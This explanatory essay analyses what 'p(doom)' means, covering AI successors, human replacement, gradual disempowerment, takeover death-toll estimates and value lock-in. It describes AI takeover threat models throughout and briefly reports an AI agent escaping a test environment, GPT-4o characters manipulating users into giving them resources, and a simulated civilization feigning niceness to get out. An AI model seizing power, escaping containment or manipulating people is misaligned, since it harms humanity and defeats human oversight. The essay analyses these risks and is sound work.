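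Even if digital minds had existed at some point, the AI systems in charge might not be conscious. One respondent suggested that a superintelligence might have no reason to create digital minds. Another thought that AI systems that had taken power from humans might try to become conscious out of curiosity.

### What the successors want

A conscious AI might still make a poor ruler of the universe. Christiano discussed this problem in his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, where an "unaligned" AI is one that is not trying to do what its makers want. As *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* explains, he separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning a being that we can wrong by hurting it, and whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. You can think it wrong to torture a tyrant without wanting him in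 power, and you can think the same about an AI.

Christiano thinks the comparison with children makes people too optimistic. A corporation is also a human creation, and it can grow very powerful while pursuing little except profit. We might build AI that resembles a corporation more than a child. An automated company that filled the galaxy with its operations would not obviously be a worthwhile successor.

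Christiano thinks that some unaligned AI could be a good successor. In his hypothetical example, we simulate the evolution of life on a computer repeatedly until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. We then test whether its members are "nice", which includes whether they would give the same chance to a civilization they had simulated. If they are, we tell them about the real world and hand it over to them. Nobody has aligned these beings with human wishes, but they evolved and formed societies as we did, and Christiano doubts that moral value depends on the fine details of human history.

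*The Good Successor* points out that "nice" has no precise meaning here, that a simulated civilization might pretend to be nice to get out, and that running the simulations could cause a great deal of suffering. The example also has little bearing on the AI systems that companies actually make, since they do not come from simulated evolution.

Christiano concludes that we should prefer aligned AI even if we knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI would let people decide on a handover later, and a handover may be irreversible. He would keep the good successor as a backup in case alignment proves too difficult. On his view, whether "AI replaces humanity" counts as doom depends on which AI replaces it.

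The AI researcher Jan Kulveit defended a stricter version in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He allows that a much wiser humanity might choose some sort of handover after long reflection, but says this would be very different from one that competition forces on us now. He accuses successionists of retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that some kind of succession may eventually be desirable, while otherwise arguing as if they had shown that whichever succession happens by default will be good.

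### The fragility of human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI takeover, thinks that succession by default would be close to worthless. He argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. He says he would be glad to see a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, though people sometimes take his argument as prejudice against unfamiliar minds. But he doesn't expect such a galaxy unless somebody who values it makes it happen.

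He argues that human values have many parts, and that losing one can ruin the whole. He imagines a mind with nearly all our values except our dislike of boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

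Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition would seem pointless only to a mind that already disliked repetition, so being superintelligent would not by itself lead a machine to avoid it. Evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty. A machine with some other goal would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option it had found.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, says in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would be "absolutely thrilled" by AI that cared about conscious beings everywhere, including very alien ones. He does not think we are on course to build it. Soares and an optimistic successionist may therefore want the same future and disagree only about how likely it is.

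The researcher Matthew Barnett disputes the forecast. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argues that people expect unaligned AI to be worthless largely because they picture a paperclip maximizer, or something else with random goals. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that AI systems will think like us in many ways. He also objects on moral grounds that we let other people vote and own property even when we strongly dislike their values, and he considers it arbitrary to refuse AI systems the same respect because their values are not human.

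Barnett's forecast looks more plausible than it would have in 2009, because developers now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing. But an AI could learn what people value without caring about it, as a con artist can understand kindness without being kind. Yudkowsky's claim also seems too strong for successors that are only partly like us. An octopus shares few of our values, but a planet of contented octopuses would surely be better than one covered in paperclips. If worth comes in degrees, some successors would preserve part of what we care about, and a forecaster would have to decide how much is enough to count as survival.

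### The people who are replaced

All of these arguments judge the successors. Many people's main objection to replacement by AI is what would happen to the humans.

A commenter on the forum post *Taboo P(doom)* distinguishes two versions of doom in which everyone dies. In one, nothing of moral value replaces us. In the other, conscious machines spread a rich culture through the universe. The commenter calls the second "maybe not so bad", since we were all going to die eventually. But murder victims would also have died eventually, and we do not usually think this excuses murder.

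A person-affecting view supports this objection. If failing to create happy beings is no great loss, then creating trillions of happy machines would do little to make up for the people who died. On the total view, the machines' happiness could outweigh the deaths many times over. Someone who holds the total view need not approve of the killing, though, because they may also believe that people have rights nobody may violate for the sake of a better outcome.

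This is awkward for definitions based on the value of the future, because they depend only on how good the outcome is. Someone could call the killing the worst crime in history and still deny that it was an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense. Most people would expect "doom" to include the murder of everyone they know.

Suppose AI replaces humanity without killing anyone. People live long, comfortable lives and have fewer and fewer children, until the last person dies peacefully in 2250. On a person-affecting view, there may be nobody who is worse off, but someone who values humanity for its own sake can still regard this as a terrible loss.

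Kulveit argues that replacement would be illegitimate as well as risky. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also thinks that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come later, and that doing so would betray the generations who struggled to get us here.

Sutton's remarks to Patel suggest the reply that most people have never had much say in what happens to the world. They do not choose who controls nuclear weapons, and even citizens of democracies have little control over their governments. That is true, but a complaint about how the world works now hardly justifies leaving people out of an even larger decision.

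Human agreement to be succeeded by AI would not settle whether the outcome counts as survival if AI had manipulated people into agreeing. Kulveit notes that some characters played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A more capable system might persuade most of humanity to step aside even if it had no good reason why they should. Even a free and well-informed vote would leave open what to do about the people who voted no.

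### Separating the forecasts from the values

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, treats the question of whether AI will be our protector or our successor as a dispute about both forecasts and values. Some speakers it covers argue that machines could carry life from Earth, and something of the human legacy, into space even if biological humans die. To assess this argument, we need to know how likely machines are to do this and whether that legacy is what we wanted to save.

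The table divides up the main questions in the same way.

| Question | Kind | What a forecaster has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone die because of the replacement? | Empirical | Whether AI killed people, or they died naturally and had no children |
| Are the successors conscious? | Empirical | What consciousness requires, for which there is no agreed test |
| Do they fare well? | Both | What their lives are like, and what makes a life good |
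| Do they value what we value? | Both | What they pursue, and which human values are essential |
| Did humans consent? | Both | What people agreed to and why, and whose agreement was necessary |
| Which of these conditions must hold for the outcome to count as survival? | Moral | Which losses a good successor can make up for |

Whether a machine is conscious is an empirical question even if people never agree on the answer, because they disagree about what the machine is like rather than about what is worth wanting. Some cases are borderline. If someone copies their mind onto a computer and their body dies, people with the same medical facts will disagree about whether that person is dead.

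How an AI gains power is also evidence about how good its civilization would be. An AI that kills billions of people to gain power probably cares little about the welfare of others, so its civilization is less likely to be a good one than that of an AI that waits for permission.

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity entirely. That 10% consists of an 8% chance of a replacement in which AI kills people and a 2% chance of a peaceful handover that people freely agree to. These numbers are invented, like Ana's.

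| How AI replaces humans | Probability | Chance that the successors flourish | Replaced by flourishing successors | Replaced by other successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By killing them | 8% | 30% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| By a free and peaceful handover | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| **Total** | **10%** | **40%** | **4%** | **6%** |

If Carla cares about the survival of human beings in particular, replacement adds 10 percentage points to her p(doom). If she thinks flourishing successors carry on everything that matters, it adds 6 points. If she accepts flourishing successors only when people have agreed to the handover, she leaves out just the 1.6% in the second row, and replacement adds 8.4 points.

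Another commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* proposes splitting doom by whether humans go extinct and whether the future contains much value. Carla's 4% and 6% are the probabilities of the two extinction outcomes. The other two outcomes cover futures in which humans survive, with or without control.

The choice of rule also determines which discoveries will change her p(doom). Suppose new research raises Carla's estimate of how often successors would flourish after replacing us from 40% to 60%, but she still thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will replace us. If she counts flourishing successors as survival, the contribution to her p(doom) falls from 6 percentage points to 4. Someone who saw only the lower figure might conclude that she had become more hopeful about human beings, even though she thinks it is just as likely as before that none will be left.

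## Deciding when loss of control is a catastrophe

Ana thinks a comfortable life without control is four times as likely as extinction, so most of her p(doom) depends on whether she counts that outcome as doom. That row of her list includes cases where machines seize power by force and cases where people hand it over because the machines do a better job.

### How humans could lose control

The most familiar scenario is a violent takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values overpower the people who could stop them and kill many or all of us. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding power they buy from humans in deals they largely keep.

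A takeover could also spare people, since an AI already secure in its power might have no reason to kill anyone. Shops and schools would stay open, but governments would no longer control anything important.

Gradual disempowerment involves no seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, which they think matters more, is that these institutions need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to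 be less responsive to them.

If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that second reason disappears. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure in war and diplomacy. As wages shrink, so does people's influence over what the economy produces. The state could support them with payments, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would not face that risk. All of this could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

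Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing, until almost all economic activity serves AI projects that humans do not understand. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the position of humans in this second case to that of cattle on an industrial farm.

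A later critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), identifies a shared assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Someone who doubts this should consider gradual disempowerment less likely, but the doubt doesn't affect whether it would be a catastrophe.

People could also deliberately hand control to AI that serves their wishes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agree that handing over control would be a "terrible idea".

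People can delegate a decision and still control it. A client who lets a lawyer run her case is still in charge if she can dismiss the lawyer. But if people left every difficult decision to AI for fifty years, there might be nobody left who knew enough to take over, even if the law still allowed it. Delegation would then have turned into gradual disempowerment without anyone choosing that.

### Which definitions count each outcome

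The table shows which of these outcomes count as catastrophes under each of three inclusion rules. The middle column uses Greaves's test, under which an event counts if it permanently destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future.

| Outcome | Only extinction counts | Loss of most expected value counts | Any permanent loss of control counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and kills everyone | doom | doom, unless good successors make up for the loss | doom |
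| AI takes over and spares people | not doom | depends on how people live and what the AI does with everything else | doom |
| People gradually lose influence but prosper | not doom | depends on the same two things | doom |
| People gradually lose influence and cannot support themselves | doom if everyone dies | doom in most versions | doom |
| People delegate to AI and can take control back | not doom | not doom | not doom |
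| People delegate irrevocably to AI that follows their wishes | not doom | probably not doom | doom |

Suppose Ana's 20% consists of a 6% chance of a takeover that spares people, a 10% chance of prosperous gradual disempowerment and a 4% chance of irrevocable delegation. She also gives extinction a 5% chance. She can report a p(doom) of 5% if she counts only extinction, 11% if she adds takeover, 21% if she also adds gradual disempowerment, and 25% if she adds delegation as well. A rule that counts every loss of control except those people freely choose would exclude only delegation and give 21%.

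Kulveit and colleagues class permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They say that even if people prospered, it would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. This assumes that choosing is a large part of what makes a future valuable. A reader who measures potential by how well people live could accept their whole forecast and still not consider prosperous disempowerment a catastrophe.

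Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that losing control of culture would be a catastrophe. They suggest that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and wider audiences, yet have little influence within modern states. Human culture might end up in a similar position beside AI culture. They say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry mainly that people would be unable to correct harmful ideas once those ideas had started to spread.

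Gradual disempowerment could also end in extinction, because people who lose influence may be unable to keep the resources they need to live well. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding the Earth to AI. Critch put four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Someone who counts only extinction as doom can therefore have a high p(doom) without expecting any AI to rebel.

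### How many people would survive a takeover

Some people use "AI takeover" and "everyone dies" as if they meant the same thing. Greenblatt disagrees. He estimates that a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that it would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, which means on average across all the ways it might go. The second figure comes from combining two groups of cases. Everyone dies in the 25% of cases that end in extinction, and about 35% of people die in the other 75%:

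0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

He considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, which he gives a 15% chance of causing extinction. An AI that wanted to grow quickly might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. The takeover itself adds about 5%, because killing people could help the AI win or keep power. Another 4% comes from AI that wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it might as well have killed them.

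Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because keeping humans alive would take very little of the AI's resources. Building shelters and moving people into them might delay its expansion by less than a month. He estimates that this would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive could be enough. The AI might care about humans slightly because of its training, or it might expect some other powerful being, such as an alien civilization, to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that some such motive exists and, even if one does, a 20% chance that it fails to save people, perhaps because the AI is in a hurry or racing against rivals. The chance that a weak motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70%.

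Several readers objected that an AI that cared slightly about humans would not necessarily use even a small share of its resources to keep them alive. One pointed out that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that mildly preferred that humans survive might still prefer to use the resources our survival would require for something else. Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind. Most people would not wipe out an alien species to gain a little more territory, even if they had better uses for the land, and he thinks some AI systems might show similar restraint towards us.

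His reply shows that such restraint is possible, but not that training will produce it. A commenter on Redwood's site put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Others argued that AI would have more reason to kill than the leaders of a human coup, who want living subjects to rule. In the comments on a forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt himself raised his estimate from 15% to about 25% for the chance that industrial expansion causes something like extinction.

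Even the death toll depends partly on a value judgment. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their minds, without informed consent, so thoroughly that they become very different people. He also counts people as dead if the AI copies their minds onto a computer against their will, unless they would be content with this after reflection. One commenter expected many people, especially religious ones, to find life as an uploaded mind more frightening than ordinary death. Someone who counts every uploaded mind as a death would expect a higher toll than Greenblatt from the same events.

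Whether p(doom) includes every takeover or only extinction can easily affect the estimate more than other disagreements do. Someone who gives takeover a 20% chance and accepts Greenblatt's original estimate will report 5% if only extinction counts and 20% if every takeover counts. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do, but they can still change p(doom) a great deal.

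### Keeping one star

Suppose an AI takes over without killing anyone and gives humanity the solar system. People govern themselves there, cure their diseases and live in peace for as long as the Sun can support them. The AI takes the rest of the reachable universe, which contains about 4 billion galaxies. At roughly 100 billion stars per galaxy, humans keep one star out of about 400 quintillion.

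This arrangement is a catastrophe by the usual reading of Bostrom's definition, since humanity has permanently lost nearly all its room to grow. Many people would still happily accept it, because nobody dies, almost everyone lives better than they do now, and the lost galaxies are ones that no human has visited or made plans for.

Someone who expected a future like this could honestly give a p(doom) of 20% and a probability of existential catastrophe above 90%. The 20% would cover extinction and lives of misery, while the higher figure would also include the comfortable futures in which AI kept most of the universe. A listener who heard only the 20% might think that humanity spread through space in the other 80% of futures.

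The example is less far-fetched than it sounds, because Greenblatt's argument about resources also applies to it. He estimates that giving humans a whole star would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of a patient AI's long-run resources.

Bostrom's wording can cover AI as well as humans, so whether the loss of control is a catastrophe also depends on what the AI does with the other galaxies. Someone who accepts AI successors could say that little had been lost if the AI filled them with flourishing minds. But some people who had been happy with one star might reconsider if it filled the other galaxies with paperclips.

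An AI that left us the Sun out of kindness would probably also do something worthwhile elsewhere. But if it spared us only because it expected a reward, our survival would be much weaker evidence about its values.

In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The poll asked readers to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom, from a list that ran from mass suffering and extinction to bloodless takeovers and a rise in inequality. The group is far too small to represent anyone else, but its other answers show how much the definition can affect p(doom). The median probability of mass death, if someone builds AGI, was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%, although only a handful of people answered that question. A person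 who gave both median answers would report a p(doom) of 15% under the majority's definition and 30% if disempowerment counted.

### What the Summit respondents meant by 25%

Existential risk professionals also disagree about disempowerment. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

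The published results cover 59 people. Their median answer was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because a group of high answers pulled it up. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

These people are not a fair sample of experts on AI. Those who already think the danger is serious are more likely to make a career of it and to be invited, and the results leave out anyone who did not agree to share their answers publicly. One critic said the meeting favoured a particular intellectual circle, and guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The question also isn't limited to AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. One respondent said most of their probability for full extinction came from the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear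 war after civilization collapsed.

"Extinction or permanent disempowerment" sounds much more precise than "doom". The comments show that respondents still took it in different ways:

- One did not count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences" (what people would want after careful thought) kept a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today were no longer around.
- Another counted only futures that preserved few or none of our values. This respondent left out any future in which people deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many of those values, even if AI made the decisions.
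- A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.
- A fourth found the term hard to define, and asked how far most of us control what we do with our time even now.

The first two respondents left out two futures in which humans could permanently lose the power to decide what happens, although the question, taken literally, seems to include them. The third apparently answered the question as written, but their estimate includes some outcomes they would not consider bad.

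The median of 25% therefore combines answers to different questions. For example, in a survey with three respondents who answer 10%, 25% and 60%, the middle respondent might have left out a further 25% chance that people hand power to a chosen successor. If the organisers had told everyone to count such handovers, that person would have said 50%, and the median would have doubled without anyone changing their expectations.

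If the respondents who reinterpreted the question only excluded outcomes, the median for the literal question must be at least 25%. But the median probability of a future that respondents consider terrible could be lower, because people like the third respondent included outcomes they might not mind. Nobody can calculate either correction from the published results, because most respondents did not explain how they understood the question. The 25% is also not an estimate of the probability of extinction, although it could easily be reported as one.

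### Whether self-government matters in itself

Some of these respondents seem to care more about whether the future reflects human values than about whether humans are in charge. On the simplest version of this view, only welfare matters, and self-government is valuable because it protects people from bad rulers. People would no longer need that protection if an AI could be trusted to treat them well forever. Ana would then have no reason to count her 20% as doom unless she thought the comfortable life would go wrong, or would waste most of what the future could have offered.

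Altman and Brockman took a different position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They wrote that people must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future", and that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders that control. They also credited AI with speeding up science and helping to find treatments for diseases, so they are saying they would give up a great deal to keep that control.

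Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. This could mean that they value control for its own sake, or that they would not trust any AI to stay aligned once people could no longer correct it. Someone who cares only about welfare could agree with the second point.

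The statement also does not show that losing control would be a catastrophe. It ranks a world without superintelligence above one in which superintelligence is in charge, but does not specify how much better the first would be. A person can turn down a better-paid job because the manager is a bully without believing that taking it would have ruined their life.

The statement is fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it leaves out where the first limit on AI capability should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen if a company broke it. OpenAI does report one sacrifice it made in September, when it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents got out of a test environment, at what it calls "a real competitive cost".

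The most direct way to test whether control matters in itself is to imagine two worlds in which people are equally healthy and happy. In one, they make the big decisions themselves, while in the other an AI makes them and nobody can overrule it. Many people would choose the first. But it is hard to imagine an all-powerful ruler without suspecting that it will eventually harm its subjects, so their choice may reflect a fear about welfare that the example was supposed to rule out.

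The fear would be reasonable. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions have treated people fairly well because the institutions needed them. People who had lost all their bargaining power would depend on their rulers' goodwill and could do nothing if they lost it. This makes control valuable as insurance even to someone who cares only about welfare. How valuable it is depends on how likely the AI is to change, a factual question that two people can investigate together.

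Insurance is not the only reason to value control. An adult whose relatives made every decision for her, however wisely and kindly, would have something to complain about even if she was content. A single vote almost never decides an election, yet people object strongly when somebody takes theirs away, apparently because they want to be among those who decide.

These examples make it plausible that a comfortable future without control would lack something important, but they do not show that it would be nearly as bad as everyone dying. The woman with the controlling relatives has lost something that matters, but very few people would say that she might as well be dead. So a person can value self-government for its own sake and still leave comfortable disempowerment out of their p(doom). To include it under Greaves's definition, they would have to believe that losing self-government, together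 with anything else AI control took away, removed most of the future's value.

Whether losing control is a catastrophe may depend on which kind of control people lose. An AI that decided every question of war, law and space settlement could still leave people free to choose their work, partners and religion. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that Altman opposes a future in which people only perform tasks that AI systems consider worthy of reward. That would restrict people's everyday lives as well as their say in government. In the one-star example, humans fully run their own affairs but have no influence over the rest of the universe, and they would keep their independence only as long as the AI allowed it.

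A dictator could also use obedient AI to rule the world permanently. Nearly everyone would lose control, but a human would still be in charge, so a definition that counted only losses of control to AI would leave this out. Anyone who counts rule by AI as doom because ordinary people would have no say should count this dictatorship too. Of the 59 Summit respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

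## Deciding how far a future may fall short

Ana gives a 75% chance to futures in which humans keep control, and she counts none of them as doom. Some of them could still be rather poor. Suppose the world's governments agree in 2080 on a constitution that nobody can ever amend, and set AI systems to enforce it forever. Nobody goes hungry, and elections are fair. But the constitution lets people do whatever they like to the conscious machines they own, and it forbids anyone to settle outside the solar system.

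Such a constitution would lock in mediocre values, though the people living under it might be content and might even be better off than we are. Michael Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, calls a future disappointing if civilization avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realizes its potential. In the essay's main example, recent trends continue: the population settles at about 10 billion, poverty ends, people become somewhat happier, wild animals go on suffering, and nobody moves to another planet. Dickens allows that this might technically be an existential catastrophe, but treats it separately because people rarely use the term for anything so mild.

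Anyone who defines existential catastrophe by lost value has to decide whether futures like these count. They need a threshold for how large the loss must be, like the α in Greaves's formula, and a baseline to measure it against.

### The threshold and the baseline

Suppose Dina divides the possible futures into four kinds. She gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future she thinks humanity could reach a value of 100. The table shows which futures count as doom under four rules. The numbers are invented.

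| Future | Value | Probability | Below 10% of the best | Below 50% of the best | Loses over 90% of expected value | Loses over half of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 10% | doom | doom | doom | doom |
| People live comfortably but never leave the Earth | 5 | 25% | doom | doom | not doom | doom |
| People settle the stars but treat digital minds badly | 40 | 45% | not doom | doom | not doom | not doom |
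| People settle the stars and nearly everyone flourishes | 100 | 20% | not doom | not doom | not doom | not doom |
| **p(doom)** | | | **35%** | **80%** | **10%** | **35%** |

The expected value is 0.10 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.20 × 100 = 39.25. A future that loses over 90% of this is worth less than about 3.9, and one that loses over half is worth less than about 19.6. Dina can therefore report 10%, 35% or 80%.

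A value such as 40 may look arbitrary. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives such numbers a definite meaning. In an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for that series, a future is worth 40 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the guaranteed future is better than the gamble should give it a higher number. (Thinking that the gamble is better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, since it may be wrong to gamble with other people's lives.)

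No fact about the world makes 50% the right threshold rather than 10% or 90%. Bostrom's definition requires a "drastic" loss, but readers might disagree about whether achieving only 90% of the best future's value would be a drastic loss or a triumph. Rob Bensinger's survey of AI safety researchers asked about lost value but did not specify a percentage either.

Any threshold also hides changes that don't cross it. If better lives raised the value of Dina's Earthbound future from 5 to 9, her p(doom) under the 10%-of-the-best rule would stay at 35%. A further rise to 11 would cut her p(doom) to 10%.

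The baseline is a value choice because it depends on what we regard as a loss. People who measure against the best possible future count every missed opportunity as a loss, including ones that nobody expected to have, while those who measure against the expected future count only a fall below what was already expected.

When catastrophe is measured against the expected future, becoming more pessimistic can lower a person's p(doom). Suppose Dina raises the probability of the future in which people never leave the Earth to 85%, leaving 3% for the future worth 40 and 2% for the best one. The expected value drops to 7.45, so a future now counts as a catastrophe only if it is worth less than about 3.7, half that value. Only extinction is that bad, so her p(doom) falls from 35% to 10%. If she instead counts futures worth less than 10% of the best one, her p(doom) rises from 35% to 95%.

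Readers of the paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagreed about a related case, in which humanity loses a small chance of colonizing the galaxy that had accounted for most of the future's expected value. One reader doubted that this was a catastrophe. Another replied that it was exactly what Bostrom had in mind, even if billions of people went on to live good lives.

Someone could also measure a future against the present, which is usually a more forgiving standard. In a comment on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert described a study whose participants rated how good the world would become if humanity survived for a very long time. Their average answer was 4.48 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as now and 7 meant much better. The future they expected is satisfactory compared with the present, but it could be a catastrophe compared with the best possible future.

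### How mediocre values could become permanent

Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. Later generations could abolish them partly because the people who defended them grew old and died.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe how AI could remove this escape route. An AI system that enforces a constitution need not age. It can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals have not changed.

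Space settlement could have a similar effect. The distances between stars are so great that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, for example by surrounding it with clouds of dust or threatening to destroy everything of value there. If so, whoever arrived first could keep their territory indefinitely and run it by their own values.

A short period of power might be enough to lead to a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures ten years in office and uses them to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator can make the regime permanent.

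They think some kind of lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. This estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. An AI guarding a constitution for a million years would have to keep learning about the world, and its understanding of words like "person" and "harm" might change as it learned.

People also disagree about which values are mediocre. MacAskill and Moorhouse list some of the things that people with different moral outlooks condemn in today's world. An opponent of abortion objects to the more than 70 million abortions a year, a socialist to extreme inequality, and an environmentalist to the destruction of species. All three might agree that locking in today's values would be a disaster, but each might want to lock in values that appall the others.

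### How demanding a near-best future is

MacAskill and Moorhouse use what they call "common-sense utopia" to test the natural idea that a rich and free society would already be most of the way to the best future. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They live much as they please, on Earth or elsewhere. Cooperation has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and machines suffer very little.

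This society could still be making an enormous mistake without noticing. If the total view is correct, its population may be far too small. If only conscious experience matters, its people are using resources for art and friendship that could have run machines that feel bliss. But if art and friendship matter in themselves, switching to the bliss machines would lose nearly everything of value.

Sometimes no choice is safe. If the law gives digital minds no rights, their owners may treat them badly. If it gives them votes, they could soon outnumber humans and take over the government, which anyone who thinks human values are especially important would consider a disaster.

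MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum, so that a very low score on one factor makes the whole future much less valuable. They compare this to a person who has everything else but is severely depressed, and whose well-being may be closer to average than to the best. In a toy model, they give a future five independent scores, each a random number between 0 and 1, and multiply them together. The average score is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, about 7% as much.

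If Dina accepted this model and counted every future worth less than 10% as much as the best one as a catastrophe, her probability of existential catastrophe would be about 80%, even if she were certain that humanity would survive.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that scores between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, although such futures are easy to imagine. The model also assumes that the scores are independent, but a society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably be careful about other moral questions too. If good decisions tend to occur together, very good futures are more common than the model implies.

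How high a standard the best future sets also depends on whether value has a ceiling. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well, a society confined to one solar system can never come close to the best future. If value levels off, a common-sense utopia might be close to it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even views with a ceiling on value can be hard to satisfy. One natural version limits the total of good things and the total of bad things separately, in similar ways, and then adds the results. If a civilization fills 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources to produce suffering, it produces a whole star system of suffering, which is enough on this view to keep the future below half of the best possible value. They conclude that only a narrow range of moral views makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and that those views have serious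 problems.

Someone who cannot choose between moral views might average the values those views assign to a future. In one example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on one view and 0.8 on each of two others. A person who finds the three views equally plausible would value it at about 0.53, just above a 50% threshold. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. Other ways of comparing the views can reverse which of two policies looks better.

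MacAskill thinks we have more than an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but he expects the future, if we survive, to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If those figures were exactly 80% and 10%, guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible future's value in expectation, and making the futures in which we survive as good as feasible would add 72%.

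MacAskill reserves "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value, so he puts the risk at under 20%. If every surviving future were worth 9% of the best one, someone who shared his expectations but counted any future worth less than 10% of the best as an existential catastrophe would put the risk at 100%.

### Maxipok and the all-or-nothing assumption

Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it would work on lowering existential risk and not worry about how good an OK future would be.

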